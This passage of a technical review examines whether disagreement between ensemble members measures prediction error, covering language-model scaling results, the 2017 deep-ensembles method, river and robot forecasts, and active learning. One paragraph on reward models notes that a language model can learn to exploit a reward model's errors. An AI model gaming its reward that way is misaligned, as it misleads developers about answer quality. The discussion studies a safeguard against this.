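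Averaging does not remove the errors that the networks share. Large groups agree because averaging has removed the training randomness, and they would agree just as closely on a wrong answer. Kirsch also used the disagreement to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from photographs of house numbers, which the networks had not trained on, and this worked slightly less well as the groups grew.

Kirsch hypothesizes that something similar happens inside a single wide network, which may act like an average of many smaller ones, and reports results that fit this idea. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then searched one wide network for ten smaller networks and found that these disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained ones. But the search rewarded the smaller networks for differing,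 so some of that disagreement comes from the method. The fall in disagreement did not harm ranking in this experiment, because the wider ensembles were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing.

### The visible and invisible parts of a language model's error

A fall in disagreement is a problem only if the error falls more slowly. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured both in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. Each member is a language model that outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss is negative log-likelihood.

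Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because the next token is partly unpredictable. Call this floor E. For a calibrated model, the loss above the floor is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Let L̄ be the average loss of the members and L_pool the loss of their pooled prediction. Then

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_pool) + (L_pool − E).

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call L̄ − L_pool the visible part, because it comes from differences between members and is zero when they agree. The invisible part, L_pool − E, is the error that remains after pooling. They mostly pool by averaging the members' log probabilities and rescaling so that the pooled probabilities sum to one. With this method, the visible part can be calculated from the predictions without knowing which token came next.

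Squared error splits the same way. Suppose the true average flow of a river is 100 and two point predictors output 104 and 108. Their squared errors are 16 and 64, which average 40, and the pooled prediction of 106 has a squared error of 36. The visible part is the difference, 4, which equals the variance of the two outputs. Disagreement therefore accounts for only one-tenth of the average error, and the rest is invisible because both members are too high.

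Disagreement between members equals the amount by which pooling their predictions lowers the loss, compared with the members' average loss. It therefore measures error that pooling has already removed and misses all the reducible error that remains in the pooled prediction.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared 72 ensembles of public models on web text from August 2026, a date they chose to limit overlap with the models' training data. The table shows the smallest and largest ensembles from the families whose members differ only in their random seeds. It gives the visible part in nats per byte of text, where nats are the units of a loss that uses natural logarithms.

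| Model family | Parameters per member | Visible part | Visible share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 405 million | 0.047 to 0.030 | 8% to 12% |
| DataDecide, trained on the C4 web text | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 0.038 to 0.021 | 5% to 12% |
| DataDecide, trained on the Dolma text mixture | 190 million to 1.3 billion | 0.027 to 0.020 | 9% to 12% |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.031 to 0.016 | 9% to 14% |

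Within each family, the visible part is roughly proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters. (Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the visible part "spread", but it behaves like a variance, not a standard deviation.) In the public families, γ was between 0.118 and 0.200, so a model ten times larger has a visible part 24% to 37% smaller. The invisible part fell faster, with exponents between 0.240 and 0.326, or 42% to 53% for a tenfold increase in size. In the Delphi family, a 22-fold increase in size cut the visible part by about half and the whole reducible loss by about two-thirds.

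The visible share therefore grows with model size but is still small. Extrapolating to a trillion parameters gives central estimates from 13% to 33%, depending on the model family, so most of the reducible error would remain invisible. In the small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained themselves, more training data made little difference to the visible part after an early phase. They attribute its slow fall with model size to hard-to-predict tokens, on which disagreement persists as models grow.

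The shares depend on the floor E, which nobody knows. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated a range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte by fitting the losses of many models. They capped the range at the loss of the best model they tested, since the floor cannot be higher than a loss a model has reached. The table uses the highest floor, which gives the largest shares. With the lowest estimated floor, the Delphi share grows only from 7.6% to 8.7%. With a floor of zero, it would shrink from 4.6% to 3.6%, but that floor would mean that text is perfectly predictable. In the public families, the trend reverses at floors between about 0.14 and 0.20, below the estimated range. The power law for the visible part does not depend on the floor.

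Disagreement can be useful even when it captures only a small share of the error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the error at individual points in a text by comparing the members with a much larger model. In the largest ensembles of the public families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this error, while the entropy of a single model's prediction explained 10% to 27%. In their own small models, entropy was the better predictor. Disagreement was also higher, sometimes several times higher, on specialised material such as chess games, folk tunes and formal mathematical proofs, so it does respond to unfamiliar inputs.

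### When an ensemble beats one larger model

Because pooling lowers the loss by exactly the visible part, the two power laws also predict when it is better to train several models than one large one. Compare two pooled models of N parameters each with a single model of 2N parameters trained on the same data. Suppose the part of the loss that depends on size is aN^(−α), and the visible part for two members is (c/2)N^(−γ). The larger model lowers the loss by a(1 − 2^(−α))N^(−α). Since α is larger than γ, this gain shrinks faster than the gain from pooling, and the pair wins at every size above

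N* = [2a(1 − 2^(−α)) / c]^(1/(α − γ)).

The exponents are close together, so N* is a high power of the quantity in brackets. If the exponents differ by 0.1, the power is 10, and a 10% error in the brackets changes N* by a factor of about 2.6. The estimates from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore span wide ranges. They put the threshold between 2.9 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion parameters per member for Pythia models with the same training data, and between 20 billion and 750 billion for DataDecide models with the same total training compute. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty about the floor, so the true uncertainty is larger.

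Most of the measured ensembles had a higher loss than the larger single model, although the gap generally narrowed with size. In one comparison, a pair of DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each beat a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same data. The pair tied with a 598-million-parameter model that was trained on more data using the same amount of compute as the pair.

### Members that share part of their training

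Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so a common shortcut is to train one model partway and then let several copies continue separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on small models of up to 170 million parameters. Each copy started from the same partly trained model and went through the remaining data in a different order. If f is the share of training that the copies have in common, the share of the visible part that they lose, compared with fully independent models, is roughly

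0.857 × f^0.445.

Copies that share half of their training lose about 63% of the visible part, and copies that share 90% lose about 82%. The formula gives 86% for copies that share all of their training, which is wrong because those copies are identical and must lose 100%. Each model size also had only one starting model and one independent model for comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain.

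LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes even less compute, because it freezes the weights of a pretrained model and trains only a small set of additional weights. Pairs of LoRA models that started from the same late checkpoint had a visible part a quarter to half as large as that of pairs of full copies from that checkpoint. The full copies had kept only about 25% to 38% of the visible part of independent models, so the LoRA pairs kept between about 6% and 19%.

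Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried, at four model sizes, to recover the lost disagreement by rewarding members for it during training. Disagreement grew by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the members' own losses also rose, cancelling 93% to 106% of the gain. The additional disagreement came mostly from making the members worse, and the pooled prediction hardly improved.

Shared training is a particular concern for reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers use these scores to train the language model, which can then learn to give answers that exploit the reward model's errors. One proposed safeguard is to train several reward models and lower the score of any answer on which they disagree. If they all start from the same pretrained model and differ only in a short last stage of training, they are much like the late copies. When the shared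 pretraining leads all of them to overrate an answer, there is little disagreement to expose the error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured text prediction, not the scoring of answers, so their percentages may not carry over to reward models. Reward models that start from separately pretrained models should share fewer errors, but they cost much more to train and could still share errors from using the same human ratings.

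## Learned variance against ensemble spread in the 2017 experiments

Researchers who use ensemble spread as an error bar usually cite Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Their paper appeared at a workshop in December 2016 and, in a longer version, at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. They recommended a different method, which usually did much better than raw spread in their tests.

### The recipe

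For numerical outcomes, the method works as follows:

1. Give each network two outputs for an input x, a mean μ and a variance σ². A smooth function keeps the variance positive, and a tiny added constant, such as 10⁻⁶, keeps it away from zero.
2. Train the network on negative log-likelihood (NLL), treating each outcome as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
3. Repeat this for M networks with different random starts and data orders. The experiments on numerical outcomes used M = 5.
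4. Pool the M normal distributions with equal weight.

For an outcome y, the NLL is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log 2π.

A variance that is too small makes the middle term large, and one that is too large makes the first term large. In the earlier worked example, the noise had a standard deviation of 10 and the spread was 2. A forecast with the correct variance of 104 has an average NLL of 3.7, while one that uses only the spread, with a variance of 4, has an average NLL of 14.6.

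The pooled distribution is a mixture of normal distributions. Its mean and variance are

μ* = (1/M) Σ μ_m

σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σ_m² + μ_m²) − μ*².

The variance formula is a form of the law of total variance, because the average of the μ_m² minus μ*² is the variance of the members' means.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, so that quantiles would be easy to compute. In one of the published conference reviews, a reviewer asked whether there was a mathematical reason for this. A partial reason is that, if the mixture is correct, no other normal distribution has a better average NLL. But the normal distribution can approximate the mixture poorly when members disagree strongly. Suppose two members predict 90 and 110, each with a standard deviation of 2. The mixture has two narrow peaks and almost no probability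 near 100, where the single normal distribution peaks.

The original recipe also included adversarial training, which adds a copy of each training example with its inputs shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Adversarial training made no significant difference on the numerical benchmarks, and the results below are for models trained without it.

### Two made-up problems and a test of coverage

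The simplest experiment used 20 points from the curve y = x³, with normal noise of standard deviation 3. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues plotted bands of three standard deviations using the spread of five networks trained on squared error, one network with a learned variance, and five networks with learned variances. They judged that learning the variance improved the bands and that pooling five such networks improved them further, especially far from the training points. This was a judgement by eye on one small data set, but it fits the argument that spread leaves out noise, which is most of the uncertainty near the data. A single network with a learned variance has no good way to express uncertainty about the curve, which is most of the uncertainty far from the data.

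Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then added a small wave to the curve near the origin. The squared-error networks followed the wave, while the networks with learned variances mostly modeled it as noise and widened their bands there. About twenty points are too few to show which reading is right, as they acknowledged. This is a small case of the problem described in the previous section, where part of the true relation ends up in the noise estimate.

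The coverage test used Year Prediction MSD, a dataset for predicting a song's release year from features of its sound. Each test song had intervals meant to contain 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of outcomes, calculated by assuming a normal distribution. With learned variances, the percentages of true years that fell inside the intervals were close to the targets. With the spread of five squared-error networks, they were too low at every level, and the 80% intervals contained only 20% of the true years.

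A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the typical spread was about a fifth of the typical error, if the errors were normally distributed with this coverage. The root mean squared error (RMSE, the typical size of an error) was 8.9 years, so the spread would have been about 2 years. Errors in release years are probably not normal, so the figure could be somewhat different.

### NLL on the benchmark data sets

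The fullest comparison covers ten standard data sets. Most of the networks were small, with one hidden layer of 50 units (100 for the two largest data sets), and trained for 40 passes through the data. For most data sets, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues repeated the experiment on 20 random splits into training and test data. The table shows the average test NLL for seven of the data sets. Lower is better, but values can only be compared within a row because they depend on the units of the outcome. NLL can be negative because a probability density can be larger than one.

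| Data set | Five networks, spread only | Ten networks, spread only | One network, learned variance | Five networks, learned variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 17.28 | 10.61 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete strength | 16.07 | 8.96 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy use of buildings | 9.54 | 6.70 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 2.12 | 0.11 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion plant | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
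| Power plant output | 35.78 | 22.04 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein structure | 40.98 | 25.73 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

On six of the seven data sets, a single network with a learned variance did better than ten networks that used only their spread to measure uncertainty, and it took a tenth of the training compute. Adding four more networks with learned variances helped further, but by much less. These comparisons don't show whether one larger network would have given the same improvement.

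### Are five members too few?

A variance estimated from five networks' predictions is very noisy, so the comparison may seem unfair to the spread. On some inputs the networks will nearly agree by chance, making the estimated variance close to zero. Because the NLL divides the squared error by this variance, a few such inputs can make the average much worse. The large improvement from five networks to ten suggests that this happened. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of the missing noise, but their table contains enough information to do so roughly. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are not theirs.

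Suppose that, for a given input, the outputs of different training runs follow a normal distribution with variance v. The average of one over the estimated variance is then

M / ((M − 3)v)

if the estimate divides the sum of squares by M, and (M − 1) / ((M − 3)v) if it divides by M − 1. Both would equal 1/v if the estimate were exact. For five members, they are 2.5/v and 2/v. For ten, they are about 1.43/v and 1.29/v. The main term of the NLL should therefore fall by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.75 between five members and ten.

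The observed NLL fell by a factor of 1.63 on the Boston data, 1.62 on power plant, 1.59 on protein, 1.79 on concrete and 1.42 on energy. Small-sample noise therefore seems to explain most of the improvement, and the objection that five members make the spread look worse than it is is correct.

The same formulas can estimate the score of an ensemble with unlimited members. Both of them change in a straight line with 1/(M − 3), so the NLL for M members should be close to

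L + K / (M − 3),

where L is the score with unlimited members and K is a constant. Since 1/(M − 3) is 1/2 for five members and 1/7 for ten, two measured scores are enough to find L:

L = NLL of ten − 0.4 × (NLL of five − NLL of ten).

For the Boston data, this is 10.61 − 0.4 × 6.67, or about 7.9. A single network with a learned variance scored 2.55, so most of the gap between it and the ten-member ensemble remains.

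The spread can also be compared with a simple baseline that uses the average prediction of the five squared-error networks and gives every input the same error bar, equal to the RMSE of that average. The NLL of this forecast is log(RMSE) + 1.42, which can be calculated from the errors that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported.

| Data set | Spread, extrapolated to unlimited members | Same error bar for every input | One network, learned variance |
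|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 7.9 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Concrete strength | 6.1 | 3.16 | 3.22 |
| Energy use of buildings | 5.6 | 1.90 | 1.61 |
| Power plant output | 16.5 | 2.83 | 2.82 |
| Protein structure | 19.6 | 2.92 | 2.87 |

On these data sets, even the spread of an ensemble with unlimited members would do worse than one constant uncertainty for every input. On the power plant data, a score of 16.5 would correspond to a spread of about 0.7 megawatts if the spread were the same for every input, while the typical error is 4.1 megawatts. Adding members would estimate that spread more accurately but wouldn't make it larger.

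The constant error bar has a slight advantage here because its width comes from the test errors, whereas a forecaster would in practice estimate it from data held back from training. Still, it nearly matches the learned variance on four of the five data sets. The learned variance seems to have helped mainly because it was roughly the right size. Only the energy data give clear evidence that identifying the inputs that were harder to predict also helped. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against raw spread than for any particular way of learning a variance.

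The extrapolation is rough because the scores varied a lot between splits (the Boston figure for five networks is 17.28 ± 6.17) and the networks' outputs may not be normally distributed. The protein figures are steadier, at 40.98 ± 7.43 for five networks and 25.73 ± 1.59 for ten, and show one of the largest gaps. The formula also ignores a small change in the logarithmic term of the NLL, which shifts the Boston result by less than 0.1.

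The small number of networks doesn't fully explain the low coverage either. If the true release year were drawn from the same normal distribution as the five networks' outputs, the 80% intervals would contain about 65% to 69% of outcomes, depending on how the variance was calculated. Small-sample noise could explain a fall from 80% to that level, but not to the observed 20%.

### Where squared error gave better averages

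Squared-error ensembles often predicted the average slightly better than the five networks with learned variances. Their RMSE was lower on the Boston data (3.09 against 3.28), concrete (5.73 against 6.03) and protein (4.49 against 4.71), and their largest relative advantage was on the energy data (1.61 against 2.09). On the yacht data, the networks with learned variances had the lower RMSE (1.58 against 2.78).

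Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute their method's slightly worse RMSE on some data sets to the training loss, since NLL does not optimize only the average prediction. The worse RMSE matters to many users, but it is a reason to prefer squared error for the point prediction and has little bearing on how to estimate the error bar. On the energy data, the ensemble with the better average predictions had a much worse NLL, 9.54 against 1.38. Someone who wants the better average can keep it and estimate the noise separately, as Heskes did in the 1990s.

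### The naval data, where the spread was enough

The naval data set is the only one in the table on which raw spread did as well as a learned variance. The five squared-error networks scored −5.68, compared with −5.65 for one network with a learned variance and −5.63 for five. Ten squared-error networks had the best score, −5.85. These differences are small compared with the variation between splits, which was around 0.3 for most of the methods, so it is fair to call the result a tie.

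If the argument against ensemble spread is right, a tie is possible when the data have almost no noise, and these data seem to have almost none. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Condition Based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Plants* (2014), they come from a numerical simulator of a frigate's gas turbine. Each row holds 16 measurements, such as shaft torque and fuel flow, and the task is to predict the decay of the compressor or the turbine. The simulator covered a regular grid of 51 levels of compressor decay, 26 of turbine decay and 9 ship speeds. These make 11,934 combinations, the same as the number of rows, so the simulator ran once for each setting. The repository's description mentions no added noise.

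When the data has no noise, the spread at least measures the right kind of uncertainty, and on the naval data it also happened to be about the right size. It can still be far too small if the ensemble members make similar errors.

Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten networks on 85 simulations of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier, in which the thicknesses of the beam's two parts varied. In five test simulations, the movement of one point on the beam's front face fell within two standard deviations of the average prediction only 42.2% of the time, compared with the roughly 95% expected of a well-calibrated normal forecast.

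In two of the five test runs, the networks' predictions were so similar that the band was only 2.4 and 3.7 millimetres wide, and it contained the simulated movement at 5% and 6% of time steps. In the other three, coverage was 65% to 67%, but it would presumably have been much lower if one of the ten networks had not trained badly. That network's error was 6.69%, compared with about 2.5% for each of the others, and its stray predictions widened the band to 10 or 11 millimetres. Five runs and one point on the beam are a small test, but the cause of the low coverage is clear enough, since nine networks made nearly the same mistake.

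A learned variance might have helped here even though a simulation has no noise. The nine good networks had average relative errors of about 2.2% to 2.3% on the training simulations, almost as large as on the test simulations, so a variance output could have learned roughly the right error size during training and widened the band to match. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* uses a learned variance in this way for a different kind of model, and interprets it as the scale of the model's remaining errors, not physical randomness.

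### Why researchers cite the paper for raw spread

The term "deep ensembles" causes part of the confusion. The 2017 paper uses it as shorthand for ensembles of neural networks in general, but its table of results uses it for five networks with learned variances. A reader who knows only the general meaning could easily assume that any group of independently trained networks is the method that did well in the experiments.

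The paper also makes legitimate use of disagreement between members in classification, where each member outputs a probability for every class and so needs no extra output to give a predictive distribution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used this disagreement to pick out handwritten digits that were hard to classify, and they found that the members disagreed more on images unlike the training data. A network trained with squared error to predict a number has no such distribution, so someone who applies the same procedure to it unknowingly leaves the noise out of the uncertainty estimate.

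Some later descriptions of the method include only the comparison between members. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes deep ensembles as training several models and using the variance of their predictions to measure confidence. Chavare credits the 2017 paper with treating the spread of predictions as epistemic uncertainty. That is a fair description of what the spread measures, but Chavare then tests the spread as a prediction interval and concludes that the reputation of deep ensembles as a gold standard deserves scrutiny. The ten networks in that test had no variance output, so the result is evidence against point-prediction ensembles but does not test the 2017 method.

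Later papers still describe and use the original method. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it with both outputs, mean and variance, and training on NLL. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025), on networks that predict how atoms interact, uses the mixture formulas exactly as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave them.

Other researchers cite the paper for raw spread but ask less of it. Sargassum is a floating seaweed that washes up in huge mats on Atlantic and Caribbean coasts. Beron-Vera, Morell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning effective Sargassum transport dynamics from limited drifter observations*, train networks on squared error to correct the drift that an ocean model predicts for it. They use the disagreement between networks to decide how much of the correction to apply, multiplying it by

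exp(−σ²/σ₀²),

where σ is the spread of the predicted paths and σ₀ is a constant they choose. If the spread is half of σ₀, about 78% of the correction remains. If it is twice σ₀, about 2% remains. They acknowledge that the members may agree on a wrong correction. But a spread that is five times too small everywhere would do no harm here, because a σ₀ five times smaller would give the same result. The method only needs the spread to be larger where the correction is less reliable.

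## Ranking errors and sizing errors

Ranking errors means identifying which predictions are likely to be worse than others, and sizing them means estimating how wrong the predictions may be. Scaling back the Sargassum correction requires only a ranking, but setting the height of a flood barrier requires an estimate of the error's size. The spread of point predictions often ranks errors well but sizes them badly.

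### How to measure ranking and size

Suppose two ensembles make the same five forecasts, and the errors turn out to be 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. Ensemble A had spreads of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 3, which rank the errors perfectly, but every error is ten times its spread. Ensemble B had a spread of 10 for every forecast. Four of the five errors are smaller than 10, which is close to the 68% expected of a normal distribution, but a constant spread can't show which forecast has the error of 30.

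Spearman's rank correlation, a common measure of ranking, replaces each spread and each error with its rank by size, then calculates the correlation between the ranks. It is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. For ensemble A it is 1.

Another measure comes from *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018). It discards the predictions with the largest spread and checks how far the average error of the rest falls. For the five forecasts, the average error is 10. Discarding the one with A's largest spread cuts it to 5, which is the best possible result. Ensemble B can only discard at random, which leaves the average at 10 in expectation. The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) summarises this over every share φ that could go:

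AUSE = ∫₀¹ [E_spread(φ) − E_ideal(φ)] dφ.

E_spread is the error that remains after discarding the predictions with the largest spread, and E_ideal is the error that remains after discarding those with the largest actual errors. Both are fractions of the error on the full set. An AUSE of zero means that spread ranks the predictions perfectly by error.

Multiplying every spread by the same number changes neither measure, so neither can detect spreads that are all ten times too small. Checking the size of the spread requires other measures, such as coverage or the ratio of error to spread. Gallant and Wilson invert the weather forecasters' spread-skill ratio, dividing the standard deviation of the errors by the spread, with the same correction for the number of members. The result should be 1 if the outcome and the members are exchangeable.

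Even a perfect forecaster can't reach an AUSE of zero, because two days with the same predictive distribution can have very different errors. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) calculated the AUSE of the true distribution on synthetic data. It was 0.23 when the noise varied with the input and 0.59 when the noise was constant, which left no differences in uncertainty to rank.

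They also advise against Spearman's correlation because it was close to zero in their tests even for the true distribution. This advice seems doubtful. For the data with varying noise, their noise formula implies a correlation of about 0.54 (a calculation that is not in their paper), but they report 0.03. An error in their computation may explain the gap.

A theoretical result in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* suggests why an ensemble's spread might rank inputs well but have the wrong size. For simple models that fit their training data exactly and start from random weights with standard deviation α, the variance between members is (α/τ)² times the correct epistemic variance, where τ is the standard deviation that correctly describes prior uncertainty about the weights. This factor is the same for every input, so the spread ranks inputs correctly by epistemic uncertainty.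 But developers choose α to make training work well, and doubling it would quadruple the variance between members without any new information about the world. Real networks differ from these models, for example because their training is usually stopped early, so the factor may vary between inputs.

### Rivers in western Canada

Gallant and Wilson trained their ten LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a design for sequences such as daily weather) on flows from 1980 to 2005 and used data from 2006 to 2012 to decide when to stop training. They tested the networks on 877,729 catchment-days from 2013 to 2022, each being one day in one of the 269 catchments.

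The table groups the test days by how their observed flow compares with the same river's flows in the training period. The error was about 2.1 times the corrected spread for the lower nine-tenths of observed flows, and the ratio rose steeply for higher flows.

| Observed flow above the training period's | Error divided by spread | Catchment-days |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 5.7 | 100,974 |
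| 99th percentile | 10.4 | 13,295 |
| 99.9th percentile | 14.4 | 2,023 |
| Maximum | 17.9 | 603 |

If the errors were normal with a mean of zero, a 95% interval calculated from the spread alone would contain about 63% of outcomes at a ratio of 2.1 and about 8% at a ratio of 18. The rivers exceeded the old 99.9th percentile 2.3 times as often as expected from the training period, so these cases were not negligible.

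The ratio of 18 needs careful interpretation because it comes from days selected by their outcome. When a river rises above its historical maximum, the forecast is more likely than usual to have been too low. On the imaginary river from the first section, a perfect forecast has a standard deviation of 60, but on flood days alone the outcome is always 180 above the average. Gallant and Wilson subtract each group's average error before calculating the ratio, which removes part of this effect but probably not all.

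They therefore repeated the analysis with days grouped by predicted flow, which a forecaster knows in advance. The ratio rose from 2.1 in the lowest tenth to 4.4 in the ninth tenth, and was 4.3 in the top tenth. The average error in the top tenth was 0.25 millimetres of water per day (flow divided by the catchment's area), down from 1.3 with the earlier grouping. Grouping by predicted flow better shows how far a forecaster should distrust the spread on a given day. The spread was still far too small, but by a factor of about 4 rather than 18.

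Measurement error also inflates the ratio. Gauges usually record the water level, and hydrologists convert it to flow using a curve fitted to earlier measurements. In extreme floods they extend the curve beyond those measurements. Typical errors at high flows are 10% to 20%, and can be larger in extreme floods. Gallant and Wilson argue that measurement error alone can't explain the ratio's rapid growth. Scatter in the outcome raises the ratio too, so they put more weight on the ratio's growth than on its absolute value.

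Multiplying the spread by a constant can't make it match the error, because the error grows faster than the spread. Across the lower nine-tenths of predicted flows, the error grew roughly as the spread to the power 1.3 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.41), so a tenfold increase in spread came with about a twentyfold increase in error. A multiplier that is right for low flows would be too small for high ones, so Gallant and Wilson recommend a correction that depends on the flow.

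The ranking, in contrast, was close to ideal, with an AUSE of 0.071. The table shows the typical error (RMSE) on the days left after discarding some, as a share of the error on all days.

| Share of days discarded | Discarded by spread | Discarded by predicted flow | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 35% | 14% |
| 20% | 18% | 22% | 8% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 2.5% |

Discarding the 10% of days with the largest spread removed about 70% of the error. Discarding the days with the highest predicted flow did almost as well, and this requires only the forecast. By a rough calculation from the published curves, the AUSE is about 30% higher for predicted flow than for spread, and random discarding is more than ten times worse than either.

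High flows have large absolute errors, so almost any quantity that rises with flow will rank the days reasonably well. Pooling the catchments may also make ranking easier, because part of it is just separating wet catchments from dry ones. Within individual catchments, the median AUSE was about 0.14, twice the pooled figure. Spread had a clearer advantage among the top tenth of observed flows, where discarding the 10% of days with the largest spread left 61% of the error, compared with 67% when discarding by predicted flow and 21% with the ideal order.

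Good ranking also didn't imply good sizing in individual catchments. Error exceeded spread in all 269. Catchments with better rankings tended to have slightly worse-sized spreads, although the correlation between AUSE and the ratio of error to spread was weak (−0.23). The size of the spread therefore has to be checked separately from the ranking.

### A robot's learned simulator

A similar split appears in a system that predicts many steps ahead. The Robotic World Model is a neural network that learns from recordings to simulate a four-legged robot, so that a control policy can train inside the simulation. A later version, RWM-U, has five predictors and lowers the policy's reward where they disagree. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the published RWM-U model on 20 separate trajectories from ten 20-second recordings.

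Over simulations of up to 100 steps, or two seconds, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Errors tend to grow with each step, so a step counter would also correlate with them to some extent. Disagreement tracked error better than the counter did at every simulation length from eight steps up. In a test on 70 shorter stretches, it also tracked error better than the size of the model's predicted movement did. On whole trajectories, the result of that second comparison depended on the type of correlation.

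The spread was too small from the start. After one step, the average error was 8.3 times the spread, and only 16% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction (one-sigma coverage), compared with 68% for a calibrated normal forecast. After 100 steps, one-sigma coverage had fallen to 4.6%.

The drop in coverage between one step and 100 comes largely from how the model simulates. After each step, it averages the five members' predictions and starts every member's next step from that average. Suppose each step adds an independent deviation with a standard deviation of 1 to each member. If the members run separately, their standard deviation after 100 steps is 10. If they all restart from the average after every step, it stays at about 1. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, one-sigma coverage rose to 33%.

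Each member also shares 89% of its parameters with the others. A shared trunk summarizes the recent history, and five small output heads each turn that summary into a prediction. If the summary leaves out something important about the robot's movement, all five heads lack it, so they can't disagree about it. Sharing a trunk is a more extreme form of the shared pretraining that reduced disagreement between language models.

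Singh also compared separately trained networks with models that share a trunk, running each member on its own predictions. On 20 held-out trajectories, one-sigma coverage after 100 steps was 48% for the separate networks and 42% for the shared trunk. Some of the gain may come from size, since a separate ensemble has about 3.5 times as many parameters. Each member also outputs a variance, but a flaw in the training loss drives it towards zero.

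Singh then tried to correct the spread by multiplying it by a different factor for each simulation length. The factor needed for 68% coverage was 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368. With factors fitted on nine recordings and tested on the tenth, coverage within one standard deviation differed from 68% by at most ten percentage points at every length. But coverage within two standard deviations was only 84% after 100 steps, instead of 95%. The errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution, which multiplying the spread can't correct.

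It isn't known which recordings the published model trained on, so these tests may overstate its performance. The held-out recordings were definitely new to the models Singh trained. Overall coverage for those models after 100 steps was 67%, but only 72 of 180 individual checks came close enough to the target. The study covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh didn't train a control policy, so the practical harm from sizing errors is unknown.

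Tests in other fields also found spreads that ranked errors well but were the wrong size. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* compares methods for predicting air pressure on cars. One of them, dropout, measures disagreement between runs of a single network with random parts switched off. This disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error, but the errors were typically 4.3 times the reported uncertainty. *TACK* (2026) predicts how strongly certain drug molecules break down a target protein. One ensemble reached a rank correlation of 0.69, but only 80.5% of outcomes fell within two standard deviations of its predictions.

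### What a ranking is enough for

A ranking is enough when the decision depends only on the order. For example, a laboratory that can make only 100 measurements may choose the 100 inputs with the largest spread, whatever its units. But the right order depends on the purpose. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on image collections where several people labeled each image. The labels approximate the true distribution, which makes it possible to estimate how much of each error a perfect predictor would have avoided.

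On 10,000 photographs with about 50 labels each, they ranked the methods by how well each method found this avoidable error. That ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking by how well the methods chose new training data, and 0.04 to 0.18 with the ranking by how well they detected unfamiliar images. Its correlation with the ranking by how well they chose predictions to withhold was 0.96, but those two rankings can diverge on data where most of the error is unavoidable. A method that does one of these jobs well may therefore be a poor choice for another.

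**Choosing data to label.** In active learning, a model's uncertainty determines which new examples to label. Chemistry researchers use it to train networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, because each training example needs a quantum-mechanical calculation that takes a lot of computing time. They train a committee of typically three to eight networks and run the calculation where the networks disagree most. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, reviewed more than seventy studies and found that active learning in general greatly reduces the labeling needed, often by a factor of ten for networks that model one specific material. A committee trained on only 814 calculations could describe liquid water and several forms of ice.

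Ensemble disagreement can also steer a simulation towards unfamiliar arrangements of atoms. In one experiment that Chepkasov and colleagues describe, this produced 90 proton transfers within a molecule, while an ordinary simulation of the same length and temperature produced none.

But the ranking isn't always good enough. Chepkasov and colleagues report that disagreement correlated only weakly and unreliably with the true error in several recent comparisons. In at least one case, choosing examples at random worked better, because the uncertain examples included distorted arrangements irrelevant to the task. Even perfect knowledge of the current errors may not be enough. Paplhám and colleagues used the true avoidable error to choose images for labelling, and on most of their data sets this did about as well as random choice or worse. A new label is valuable if it improves predictions across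 many inputs, and an input with a large error may be too unusual for its label to do that.

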